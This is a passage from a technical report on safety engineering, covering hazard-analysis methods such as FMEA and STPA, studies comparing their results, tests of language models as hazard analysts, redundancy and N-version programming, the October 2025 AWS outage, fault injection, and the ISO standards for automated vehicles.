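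Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues explain in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis* that software can carry out its programmed actions correctly in a situation where those actions are unsafe. Software also does not wear out, and it fails in the same way every time under the same circumstances. A probability in the new box would therefore mostly reflect how often the vehicle meets circumstances in which its software fails or acts unsafely, which is much harder to look up than the failure rate of a brake.

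### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA comes from Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in which every component worked as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps, which would apply to the delivery vehicle as follows.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. Here the loss is an injury to a person, and the hazard is that the vehicle gets too close to a pedestrian to stop.
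2. Model the control structure. The driving software sends commands to the brake, the brake slows the vehicle, and the camera and radar send information back. The software also maintains a "process model", which is its current picture of the objects around the vehicle, what they are and where they are heading.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst considers four possibilities: its absence is dangerous, its presence is dangerous, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or too short a time. The brake command might be missing when a pedestrian is about to enter the vehicle's path, or present when a lorry is following closely. It might come too late, or end before the pedestrian is clear.
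4. Identify loss scenarios. The analyst works out how each unsafe control action could come about.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, illustrates the last step with a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a signal that they have touched the ground. This makes the computer's process model wrong, so the computer switches off the thruster while the craft is still in the air, and the craft crashes.

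The missing brake command has scenarios of the same form. The software does not brake because its picture of the road contains no pedestrian about to cross. Both sensors may be dead, which was already in the fault tree, or they may report correctly while the software misinterprets their data. Suppose a man is crouching at the kerb to tie his shoelace. The camera delivers a sharp image and the radar the right distance, but the software classifies him as a litter bin. It therefore predicts that he will stay where he is and the road will be clear. When he steps into the road, the vehicle is too close to stop.

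The analyst turns this scenario into a requirement, for instance that the vehicle must approach a crossing slowly enough to stop for anything at the kerb that starts to move, however the software classifies it. A later misclassification is an expected failure if the developer implements this requirement, and a capability-limit failure if the developer relies on the classifier anyway. Testing is still needed to find the triggering conditions, the scenes that the classifier will misclassify, because the analysis does not identify them.

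The team could have found the same case with an FMEA if it had listed functions instead of parts. The table would then have had a row for "tells people from objects", and Campean and colleagues would count a wrong answer from an AI component as a partial function. The practical advantage of STPA is that in its last step analysts look for wrong conclusions by the software as well as for what has broken.

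The number of hazards an STPA finds depends on how detailed the analyst's control structure is. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares the standard method with an extended version, DeepSTPA, whose control model includes the development process and the inner functions of machine-learning components. The standard method found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA took longer and was more complicated.

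### Several analyses of the same system

Competent teams analysing the same system produced very different lists of failures in studies that compared them, which suggests that these methods do not reliably find all the failures. Most of these studies took place in hospitals and chemical plants.

For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Five staff members spent two hours on SWIFT, a form of brainstorming with "what if" questions. Five others with matching jobs then spent six hours on a version of FMEA for healthcare. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. Only 16 of the FMEA group's risks had a full match on the SWIFT list, and another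 14 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group considered most serious had a full match.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of the total number of risks, with a method biologists use to count animals. If a second catch contains a third of the animals marked in the first, it probably contains about a third of the whole population. Counting partial matches as halves, the SWIFT group found 32 per cent of the FMEA group's risks. If the SWIFT group's 61 risks were also 32 per cent of all the risks, the total would be about 190. The two groups together found roughly 110, which would leave about 80 that neither listed.

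Even 190 is probably too low. The method assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, but obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The diagram also limited what either group could find, because it covered only tasks under the service's own control. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it did not fit the procedure. Nobody in either workshop mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples.

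Teams can disagree even when they use the same method. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 were common to both. The researchers also searched three years of incident reports and found 22 relevant incidents. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most frequently reported kind of incident. Ward staff almost certainly knew that doses get missed. This was an "unknown known" of the sort Aven describes, because it was absent from the analysis but a search of the organisation's own incident database beforehand would have found it.

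A comparison on a car's forward-collision system does not support the common view that STPA makes the older methods for engineered systems redundant. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) mentions that people often regard STPA's results as a superset of those from methods based on component reliability, but in this comparison one analyst using STPA found 22 hazards and another using FMEA found 21, with only 13 on both lists. Some of the difference may be due to the analysts and not to the methods. Thieme and colleagues likewise cite work on positioning systems for ships in which the two methods proved complementary.

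There is some evidence that STPA does better on software. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA were on average 12 per cent more effective than those who used FMEA and 21 per cent more effective than those who used fault trees. They also took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than the fault tree users. The gain is modest, and the extra time may account for part of it.

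The largest exercise of this kind, the European ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe seven teams' analyses of the same ammonia storage plant. The teams had the same documents, visited the site together and agreed on common assumptions, but their estimates of how often given accidents would happen differed widely. Teams that ranked accidents by probability largely agreed on the order, but their ranking could be completely different from that of teams that did not use probabilities. Lauridsen and colleagues also recall an earlier benchmark in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams, so a single team's margin is a poor guide to how far off its estimate may be.

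Potts and colleagues conclude that organisations should combine several methods with evidence from past incidents. Few do this, and only 12 of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used two techniques. For companies that build advanced AI, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes starting small, with one or two people applying STPA to a single threat and comparing the results with the hazards that the company's current methods have identified. The comparison would be worth making even if the STPA were done badly, because a small overlap would suggest that the existing list is far from complete.

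### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can fill in a hazard table in minutes, which would save much of the work. Tests published in 2026 suggest that the models write convincing entries but are bad at rating how dangerous each hazard is.

For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 cases from real automotive safety projects and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. In every case, the car malfunctions by producing drive force that nobody asked for. Each case also described the traffic, weather, speeds and other conditions. The model had to describe the hazard and then rate how often such a situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well the people involved could avoid it. A fixed table in the ISO 26262 standard converts these ratings into a risk class. The classes run from A to D, with a category below them for cases that need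 no special safety measures.

Most models were good at naming the people at risk but much worse at describing how the accident would unfold in the given situation. The best score for agreement with the experts' account was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' hazard descriptions may read plausibly, as Wu and colleagues say, but they often left out details that affect the danger. In one case, the experts described the car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance.

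GPT-5.5 scored highest on the risk class, with 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. It chose the right class in 41.5 per cent of cases. A few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. By comparison, two human reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a third settled the rest.

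The most dangerous mistake is to classify a case as needing no special measures when it needs them. The nine models made this mistake in 14.9 per cent of the cases that the experts had put in classes A to C. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the rate rose to 41.0 per cent. An engineer who accepted these ratings would list the failure but plan no measures against it. Models also rated cases too high. One put a case in class D that the experts had put in class B, because it did not take into account that the car was already slowing down and the pedestrian was 33 metres away.

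Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that divides the work between a language model and ordinary program code. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The code then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or justify why the combination does not apply, so it cannot skip one by accident. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Those counts do not show how many were correct or important.

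Such lists are hard to compare. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Matching by shared words helped, but it still found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than matching by meaning. The two researchers who compared the lists from the warfarin clinic also agreed only moderately at first on which risks were the same. The measured overlap between two analyses therefore depends a good deal on how strictly someone matched the entries.

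A model does better when given an existing analysis than when working from memory. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), a language model wrote reports on engine faults. The reports covered 34 per cent of the causal chains in the experts' FMEA when the model worked alone and 71 per cent when it was given the FMEA, so they still left out almost 30 per cent of the chains supplied. The task was to explain faults rather than predict them.

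The automotive and aircraft tests both measure agreement with what experts had already written. A model would get no credit for finding a real hazard that the experts had missed, and its score might fall. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether language models could reduce the number of unforeseen failures, which would be the best reason to use them. A fairer test would give a model a system's design files from before a known accident and check whether its list of possible failures includes the mechanism behind the accident. The model's training data would have to exclude accounts of that accident.

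### What a finished list can show

Each method lets a reviewer check for certain gaps. In an FMEA, the reviewer can confirm that every listed function has an entry for each of the seven types of failure. In a fault tree, the algebra yields every combination of the listed events that leads to the accident. In an STPA, the reviewer can confirm that the analysts considered every type of unsafe action for every command in the control structure. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for the scenarios too, partly so that reviewers can find gaps there.

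All these checks compare the list with a description of the system that people wrote, so they miss whatever that description leaves out. A part missing from the parts list gets no row in the failure table. If the delivery vehicle's control structure omits the remote operator who can order it to drive on after a stop, the analysis has no entry for that order being given while somebody is lying in front of the wheels. The types of failure are also open to revision. The 2019 car handbook describes its seven types as not exclusive, and Campean and colleagues suggest adding an eighth, for a function that acts too early. Proving that a description is complete would require a second description already known to be complete.

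Outside evidence also cannot establish whether an analysis is complete. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) acknowledges that it is difficult to assess whether any method finds all the causes of a hazard, and that studies of this question are hard to carry out. Comparing two lists, as at the warfarin clinic, gives an estimate of how many entries are missing but does not identify them, and the estimate excludes hazards outside the scope of both analyses.

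Effects are easier to list in full than causes, as Procter and Feiler's argument would suggest. STPA's four types cover the ways a brake command can be wrong, but each way can have many causes. The man mistaken for a litter bin and the wardrobe mirror that hides the road are both causes of "no brake command when a pedestrian is about to enter the path". An analyst who has listed the first has an entry under that heading, and nothing in the entry shows that the second is missing.

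## Planned responses to expected failures, and how they fail

Once engineers have listed a failure, they can plan a response to it. In most responses, a monitor detects the fault, the system isolates the faulty part so that nothing relies on its output, and a fallback takes over. If the delivery vehicle's camera fails, for example, the software isolates it by discarding its last picture, and the vehicle then uses its radar to stop.

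A failure is easy to detect when a part stops producing output, and harder when the output continues and looks plausible. A camera that repeatedly sends the same frame will pass a monitor that only counts frames. Suppose the camera fails on 1 trip in 10,000, the monitor misses 1 per cent of those failures, and the software uses the camera's data when the radar data conflicts with it. The vehicle would drive on an outdated picture on 1 trip in 1,000,000, which is 100 times the rate at which both sensors fail in the same vehicle's fault tree.

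Isolation requires knowing which part is wrong. If two sensors disagree, at least one is faulty, but the software cannot determine which. With three sensors, it can use the majority reading.

The response also has to be quick. Ledinot (2021), in *CPS Engineering*, points out that slow detection or switching lets errors spread, and that a machine may stray too far from normal operation for the fallback to bring it back. Switching can also cause problems itself. On the small cargo drone Ledinot uses as an example, some software variables may jump in value when a fallback takes over, which can jolt the motors.

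### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

Engineers describe fallbacks as fail-safe, fail-degraded or fail-operational, but they use the words inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) proposes definitions based mainly on whether the system stays safe and how much of its function it keeps. It defines a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. The examples below assume a vehicle with two electric steering motors and no mechanical link to a steering wheel.

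| Regime | What the system does after the fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Stays safe and keeps its function at full performance | One motor fails, and the other is strong enough to steer alone |
| Fail-degraded | Stays safe and keeps its function at reduced performance | The other motor is weaker, so the vehicle drives more slowly |
| Fail-safe | Gives up its function and moves to a defined condition that is safe | The vehicle abandons the trip and stops at the roadside |
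| Fail-unsafe | Cannot stay safe | Both motors fail at speed |

Each label applies to a particular combination of faults. A vehicle can be fail-operational for the loss of one motor and fail-unsafe for the loss of both. Car makers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. To give a whole system a single label, they would have to know every combination of faults, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least". The definitions also assume that the developer has fully considered the technology's limitations, so they do not cover a working camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun.

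A fail-safe design needs a safe condition to move to. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two systems that each run a pair of separately written programs and compare the results. When the programs on a Swedish railway disagree, the signals turn red and the trains wait. When the programs controlling an Airbus A310's flaps disagree, the system disconnects. The aircraft cannot wait in mid-air, so disconnecting is acceptable only because backup procedures allow the crew to fly on and land.

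Road vehicles can stop, but stopping may be dangerous on a level crossing or just beyond a bend on a motorway. Standards for automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle goes to when it cannot finish its trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition is not necessarily safe, because even the lowest risk the vehicle can achieve may be higher than the accepted level.

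Safe Halt, a German research design, addresses part of this problem. The normal driving software plans an emergency path to a stopping place, with a maximum speed for each stretch. If that software fails, a separate system follows the path, using its own obstacle detection to adjust the speed. This system can avoid hitting a stationary car on the way, but it cannot choose a better stopping place if the original one was bad, so the vehicle must keep to the planned path unless a person can take over in time.

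### Redundancy and common causes

The fault tree for the delivery vehicle assumed that the camera and the radar fail independently, each on 1 trip in 10,000. Both then fail on 1 trip in 100,000,000. Now suppose that 5 per cent of sensor failures have a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

- A shared cause disables both sensors: 5% × 1/10,000 = 5 in 1,000,000.
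- Separate causes disable both: (95% × 1/10,000)² = about 0.009 in 1,000,000.
- The brake fails, as before: 1 in 1,000,000.
- Total: about 6.01 in 1,000,000.

The total was 1.01 in 1,000,000 when the sensors were independent. Joint sensor failure has risen from 1 per cent of the total to 83 per cent, which changes the designers' priorities. Halving the brake's failure rate would now reduce the total by only 8 per cent, whereas giving each sensor its own power supply might remove most of the total.

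Shared causes would matter even if their share of failures were far below the assumed five per cent. They add as much risk as independent causes once that share equals the failure rate of a single sensor, which here is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent. The more reliable the individual parts are, the smaller the share at which shared causes become the main source of risk.

Adding a third sensor does not help if the same cause disables it too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The share of sensor failures that have a common cause is also hard to measure. At 5 per cent, the vehicle would lose both sensors about once in 200,000 trips, too rarely for a developer with a small fleet to estimate the share from its own records. The developer has to rely on judgement or on data from similar equipment.

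### Separately written programs

Duplicating software gives little protection against its design faults, because identical copies make the same mistake on the same input. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

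Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, they ran all 27 on the same 1,000,000 random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

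Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can pick one and measure the angle between the directions to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Such mistakes come from the difficulty of the problem, so keeping the programmers apart does not prevent them. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities.

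The results annoyed supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avižienis, whose definitions of fault and failure begin this report. He and his former students objected that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process, that the task was small, and that the testing was inadequate. Identical faults were rare in their own study, which used a stricter process.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults instead of testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a voting system compares the programs' outputs. They added that the critics' specification had prescribed algorithms in detail, which left little room for programs to differ. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving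 reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs that had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, and whose team included one of the critics. The evidence supports Knight and Leveson on independence. The objection about scale is fairer, since their programs had only a few hundred lines, but the critics' programs were not much larger.

Voting can still be useful despite these two results. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a group of three with majority voting failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about 1, given the individual failure rates. Voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

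Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models to write programs in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 initial tests. Of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry error. They were supposed to calculate the smallest circle that contains three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points are nearly in line. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from competing companies.

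Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the shared error, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. AI has made extra versions easier to produce, but a designer still cannot calculate their benefit by multiplying failure rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently in life-critical systems, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours.

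### Errors that the software had already reported

A fallback can also fail because nobody wrote it properly. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data on many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All five were designed to survive the loss of individual computers, yet 48 of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access.

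In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a harmless or manageable error and reported it correctly, but the code meant to handle it was wrong. The same was true of 25 per cent of the other failures. The 48 catastrophic failures break down as follows:

| What was wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error, or only wrote it to a log | 25% |
| The handler shut down the whole cluster for too wide a range of errors | 8% |
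| The handler contained a note such as "TODO" where code was missing | 2% |
| Another mistake that any test of the faulty lines would have exposed | 23% |
| A more complex mistake in the handler | 34% |
| Something other than error handling | 8% |

One MapReduce error handler with a "TODO" note brought down a cluster of 4,000 computers. HBase deleted its record of a large table before splitting the table in two. When the split failed, the error handler only logged the failure, so the data were lost.

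The programmers had foreseen these errors and set aside a place in the code to handle them, so many of the disasters were expected failures by the definitions used here. The percentages do not show how often error handling fails in general, because a handler that works leaves no failure for users to report. HBase also accounts for 21 of the 48 cases.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that Microsoft detected incidents less well in its generative AI services than in its other services. People, rather than monitors, discovered 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent of the others. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0 per cent against 3.8 per cent, and the generative AI incidents took about 70 per cent longer to mitigate. Some of them involved invalid answers from a model, which monitors may not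 distinguish from normal output.

Configuration errors caused most of the outages with a stated cause in *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), although about 46 per cent of the reports gave no cause. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, covers 11 studies of real failures, which point to slow diagnosis, complex dependencies, faulty automation and neglected architecture. These findings suggest that detection and automatic repair remain weak points, but they do not update the 92 per cent figure, which describes five systems in the early 2010s.

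### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, automation that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had built to keep its DynamoDB database service available made the service unreachable. Many other AWS products and outside companies rely on DynamoDB. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, customers had problems for over 14 hours, and the messaging app Signal was down for some users.

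AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the cause. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. Because the service runs on a large and changing set of machines, a program called the Planner regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the lists. Each copy runs in a separate data-centre zone, so updates continue if one zone fails.

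That night the following happened.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but it ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them quickly.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not repeat it.
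4. The fast Enactor started its routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one that was now in use.

DynamoDB's main address was now blank. The deletion also left an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, so people had to repair the records by hand. Running three Enactors protected against the loss of one, but it also made this accident possible, because all three changed the same record and two of them together erased it.

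AWS restored the address after about two and a half hours, but the recovery then caused another failure. EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, has a management program that must regularly renew its claim, or lease, on each physical server. Many leases had expired during the outage. When the program tried to renew them all, it took so long that the new leases expired before it finished, and it queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which cleared the queues.

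Later that morning, another safeguard made things worse. An automatic checker tests whether the machines behind AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic, are healthy. It tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so it repeatedly removed working machines and put them back. The extra load slowed the checker and triggered an automatic switch that took more healthy capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this by disabling the automatic switch.

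The page where customers report problems also failed. It had moved to another region as planned, and its designers had built it to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond properly. Instead, the system returned invalid answers, which the page accepted, and legitimate users were locked out. The frozen camera presented the same difficulty.

AWS had expected and planned for the loss of machines or zones. It probably did not foresee the collision between the Enactors, which it describes as a latent defect without mentioning any earlier analysis. Programmers have long known that a program can check a condition and then act on it after it has stopped being true, but an engineer could not work out from that general warning which two steps to test.

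AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and a new set of tests for the EC2 recovery process. The limit is useful beyond this accident because it restricts the harm from a mistaken response, whatever its cause.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Each recovery procedure may have to work in many circumstances. For the cargo drone, Ledinot counts 35 anticipated failure modes, 30 recovery configurations, 7 mission phases and 8 operator commands, which multiply to 58,800 contexts. Testing each for 20 minutes, about the length of a long mission, would take over two years of flying, even without varying the wind or icing.

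This is an upper limit, and Ledinot notes that the true number is significantly lower. A failed battery would not trigger all 30 recovery configurations. But the calculation assumes only one failure per mission, while the drone's test objectives include two. The 35 failure modes form 595 pairs, so the same multiplication gives nearly a million contexts even if each pair leads to only one recovery. A medium-size aircraft has about 6,500 failure modes.

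Designers can reduce the number of tests by keeping functions separate. If they could prove that recovery works the same way in every phase and after every command, they could test the 35 × 30 = 1,050 combinations of failure and recovery separately from the 7 × 8 = 56 combinations of phase and command, for a total of 1,106 tests instead of 58,800. This is hard to prove because a motor failure during take-off is different from one during cruise.

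Yuan and colleagues give some reason for optimism about software. Of the failures they studied, 90 per cent needed no more than three input events, such as starting a service or writing a file, and 98 per cent could be reproduced on three computers or fewer. But the order of events usually mattered, so even small tests have many variations.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and observe whether the planned response works. They might unplug the delivery vehicle's camera while it drives at various speeds, freeze the camera's picture, or make a server stop responding. This tests the whole sequence of detection, isolation and fallback, and shows how long each step takes. It can also expose common causes of failure. If cutting one power cable disables both the camera and the radar, the fault tree was wrong to treat their failures as independent.

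Developers can also estimate how often a monitor misses faults by injecting enough of them. If the monitor detects all of 300 randomly chosen camera faults, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of such faults. This holds only if the injected faults resemble the real ones. For example, unplugging the camera 300 times does not test whether the monitor detects frozen pictures.

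Choosing where to inject errors is difficult. The developers of the systems that Yuan and colleagues studied already injected errors at random, but this had not caught the failures. One HBase failure occurred only if a server died just after taking over data from another server. The faulty error handler then shut down the whole cluster. Random injection would rarely hit that moment. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from each error handler instead and constructing a test that makes it run. They estimate that simple tests or code reviews of the handlers could have caught the mistakes behind 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures.

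Fault injection could also have exposed the flaw behind the AWS outage. A test that delayed one Enactor between its check and its write, while another applied newer plans and cleaned up, would probably have produced the blank address. But someone would have had to think of injecting a delay that long. The more obvious test, killing an Enactor, would have shown the redundancy working as designed.

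Fault injection also misses failures in which no component breaks. In the low-sun case, the camera, radar and brake all work, so engineers can inject every fault on their list without discovering that the vehicle does not detect the pedestrian.

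## Finding the limits of a system before it is deployed

Before release, a developer can find a problem like low sun only by checking how a working vehicle behaves in difficult conditions. Car makers treat this as separate from preparing for broken parts, and each has its own international standard.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead camera or a steering motor that turns by itself. The developer assigns each malfunction a risk class from A to D, the same classes that Wu and colleagues asked language models to choose from. Higher classes have stricter rules for design and testing. For class D, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation.

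ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise while everything works as built. Its scope, as published by the Estonian standards body EVS, lists two sources of such hazards. The first is an insufficient specification. If the delivery vehicle's specification requires it to brake for people walking over a crossing, but nobody thought of people lying on one, a vehicle that meets the specification can still be dangerous. The second is insufficient performance, as when the specification requires the vehicle to detect pedestrians in low sun but the camera and software cannot do so reliably. The scope also includes foreseeable misuse and remote operators whose decisions affect the vehicle, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

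Some situations fall under both standards. ISO 21448 covers mud on a camera lens, because the camera still works, but if the mud stays because the washer pump has failed, ISO 26262 covers the pump. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the hardware target in ISO 26262. Developers set their own criterion for acceptable risk, and parts catalogues do not list how often a camera will miss a pedestrian.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements the two older standards with guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data used to train it. A gap in that data can produce an insufficiency that no engineer wrote into the specification. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of automated driving systems as a whole.

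### The search for triggering conditions

Under ISO 21448, the developer first declares the operating domain and then looks for triggering conditions within it. These are features of a situation that expose a limit of the system and start hazardous behaviour. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, describes the process as highly iterative. The triggering conditions guide both design changes and the choice of tests.

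The US Transportation Department published an example in 2020, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers of a Generic Level 3 Highway Chauffeur System*. A highway chauffeur drives the car on motorways while the person behind the wheel does something else but must take over when the system signals. The invented figures below show how the process might go for a lane change.

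The developer specifies that the system will operate only on motorways with separated carriageways, at up to 100 km/h and not in snow. The analysts then list what the system must perceive to change lanes safely and what could prevent it, such as worn lane markings, old markings left over from roadworks, and vehicles approaching fast from behind. Suppose the rear radar has a range of 80 metres and a lane change takes 5 seconds. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h, a motorcycle doing 190 km/h gains 25 metres on it every second and covers the 80 metres in 3.2 seconds. The motorcycle can therefore reach the car before the lane change is complete, even if the radar works properly and the software correctly finds the next lane empty.

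Next, the developer tests the response in simulation and on a track, since the calculation ignores factors such as the motorcyclist's braking. If the risk is too high, the developer can modify the function, for instance by fitting a radar with a range of 150 metres, which gives 6 seconds' warning. Alternatively, the developer can narrow the domain by ruling out lane changes on roads without a speed limit. If the fastest traffic then does 130 km/h, the old radar gives 9.6 seconds' warning, although this relies on motorcyclists obeying the limit. Either change produces a different system, so the developer repeats the steps.

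Engineers do much of the testing in simulation, because they cannot stage every scene on a real road. ASAM, commenting on a draft of the standard, noted that the draft gave no details on how to combine simulation with track tests and real driving. This gap is serious for conditions such as glare, where a simulated camera may cope with low sun only because the simulation gets the glare wrong.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous. For the highway chauffeur, the areas might include these cases.

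| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Changing lanes on an empty, dry road | A motorcycle approaching at 25 metres per second |
| Unknown | A lorry carrying a boat, which nobody considered but the software treats as an ordinary lorry | A lorry carrying road signs, one of which the software obeys |

The developer tries to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They can change the system to make a known hazardous scenario safe, or restrict the system's domain to exclude it. Further driving and simulation help them find some of the unknown ones. Before release, the developer should have evidence that the system is safe in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown hazardous one.

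Capability-limit failures do not fit neatly into this table. The delivery vehicle's developer knew about low sun but had wrongly listed it as safe. Calling the scenario unknown because the developer did not know it was hazardous would group scenarios that somebody has listed and misjudged with scenarios nobody has thought of. The misjudged ones are much easier to find, because the developer can retest the supposedly safe scenarios with the weakest evidence.

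### Why developers overestimate their systems

Difficult conditions are rare in ordinary driving, so even a large amount of it may provide little evidence about any one of them. Suppose a test fleet drives a million miles, passes a lane closure every 5,000 miles, and never enters a closed lane. It has then passed only 200 closures. If the vehicles' true error rate were 1 closure in 67, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors at all 200. Staging closures on a test track would produce evidence much faster, provided that they resembled real ones.

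An average score can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose a camera detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary light and 80 per cent in low sun, and that low sun accounts for 2 per cent of encounters. The overall score is 99.5 per cent, but about four fifths of the misses occur in low sun. Testers who score each condition separately would find this problem only if they thought to treat low sun as a separate condition.

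Engineers also rely on designs that have worked for years and then make them larger or faster, although past success is good evidence only for the conditions in which it occurred. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, used navigation software from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767. According to the official inquiry, the engineers had not protected this conversion against overflow because they believed the value would stay well below the limit. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. The value exceeded the limit, both navigation computers shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight. Amazon's Kinesis service failed in a similar way in 2020, when added capacity pushed its servers past their thread limit.

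An accurate success rate can still mislead people if the task needs a higher one. Suppose an AI agent arranges a business trip in ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. The chance that it gets the whole trip right is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for the whole trip, it would need about 99.5 per cent on each step. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. If it noticed half of its errors and retried those steps once, with the same chance of success, the 60 per cent chance would rise to about 77 per cent.

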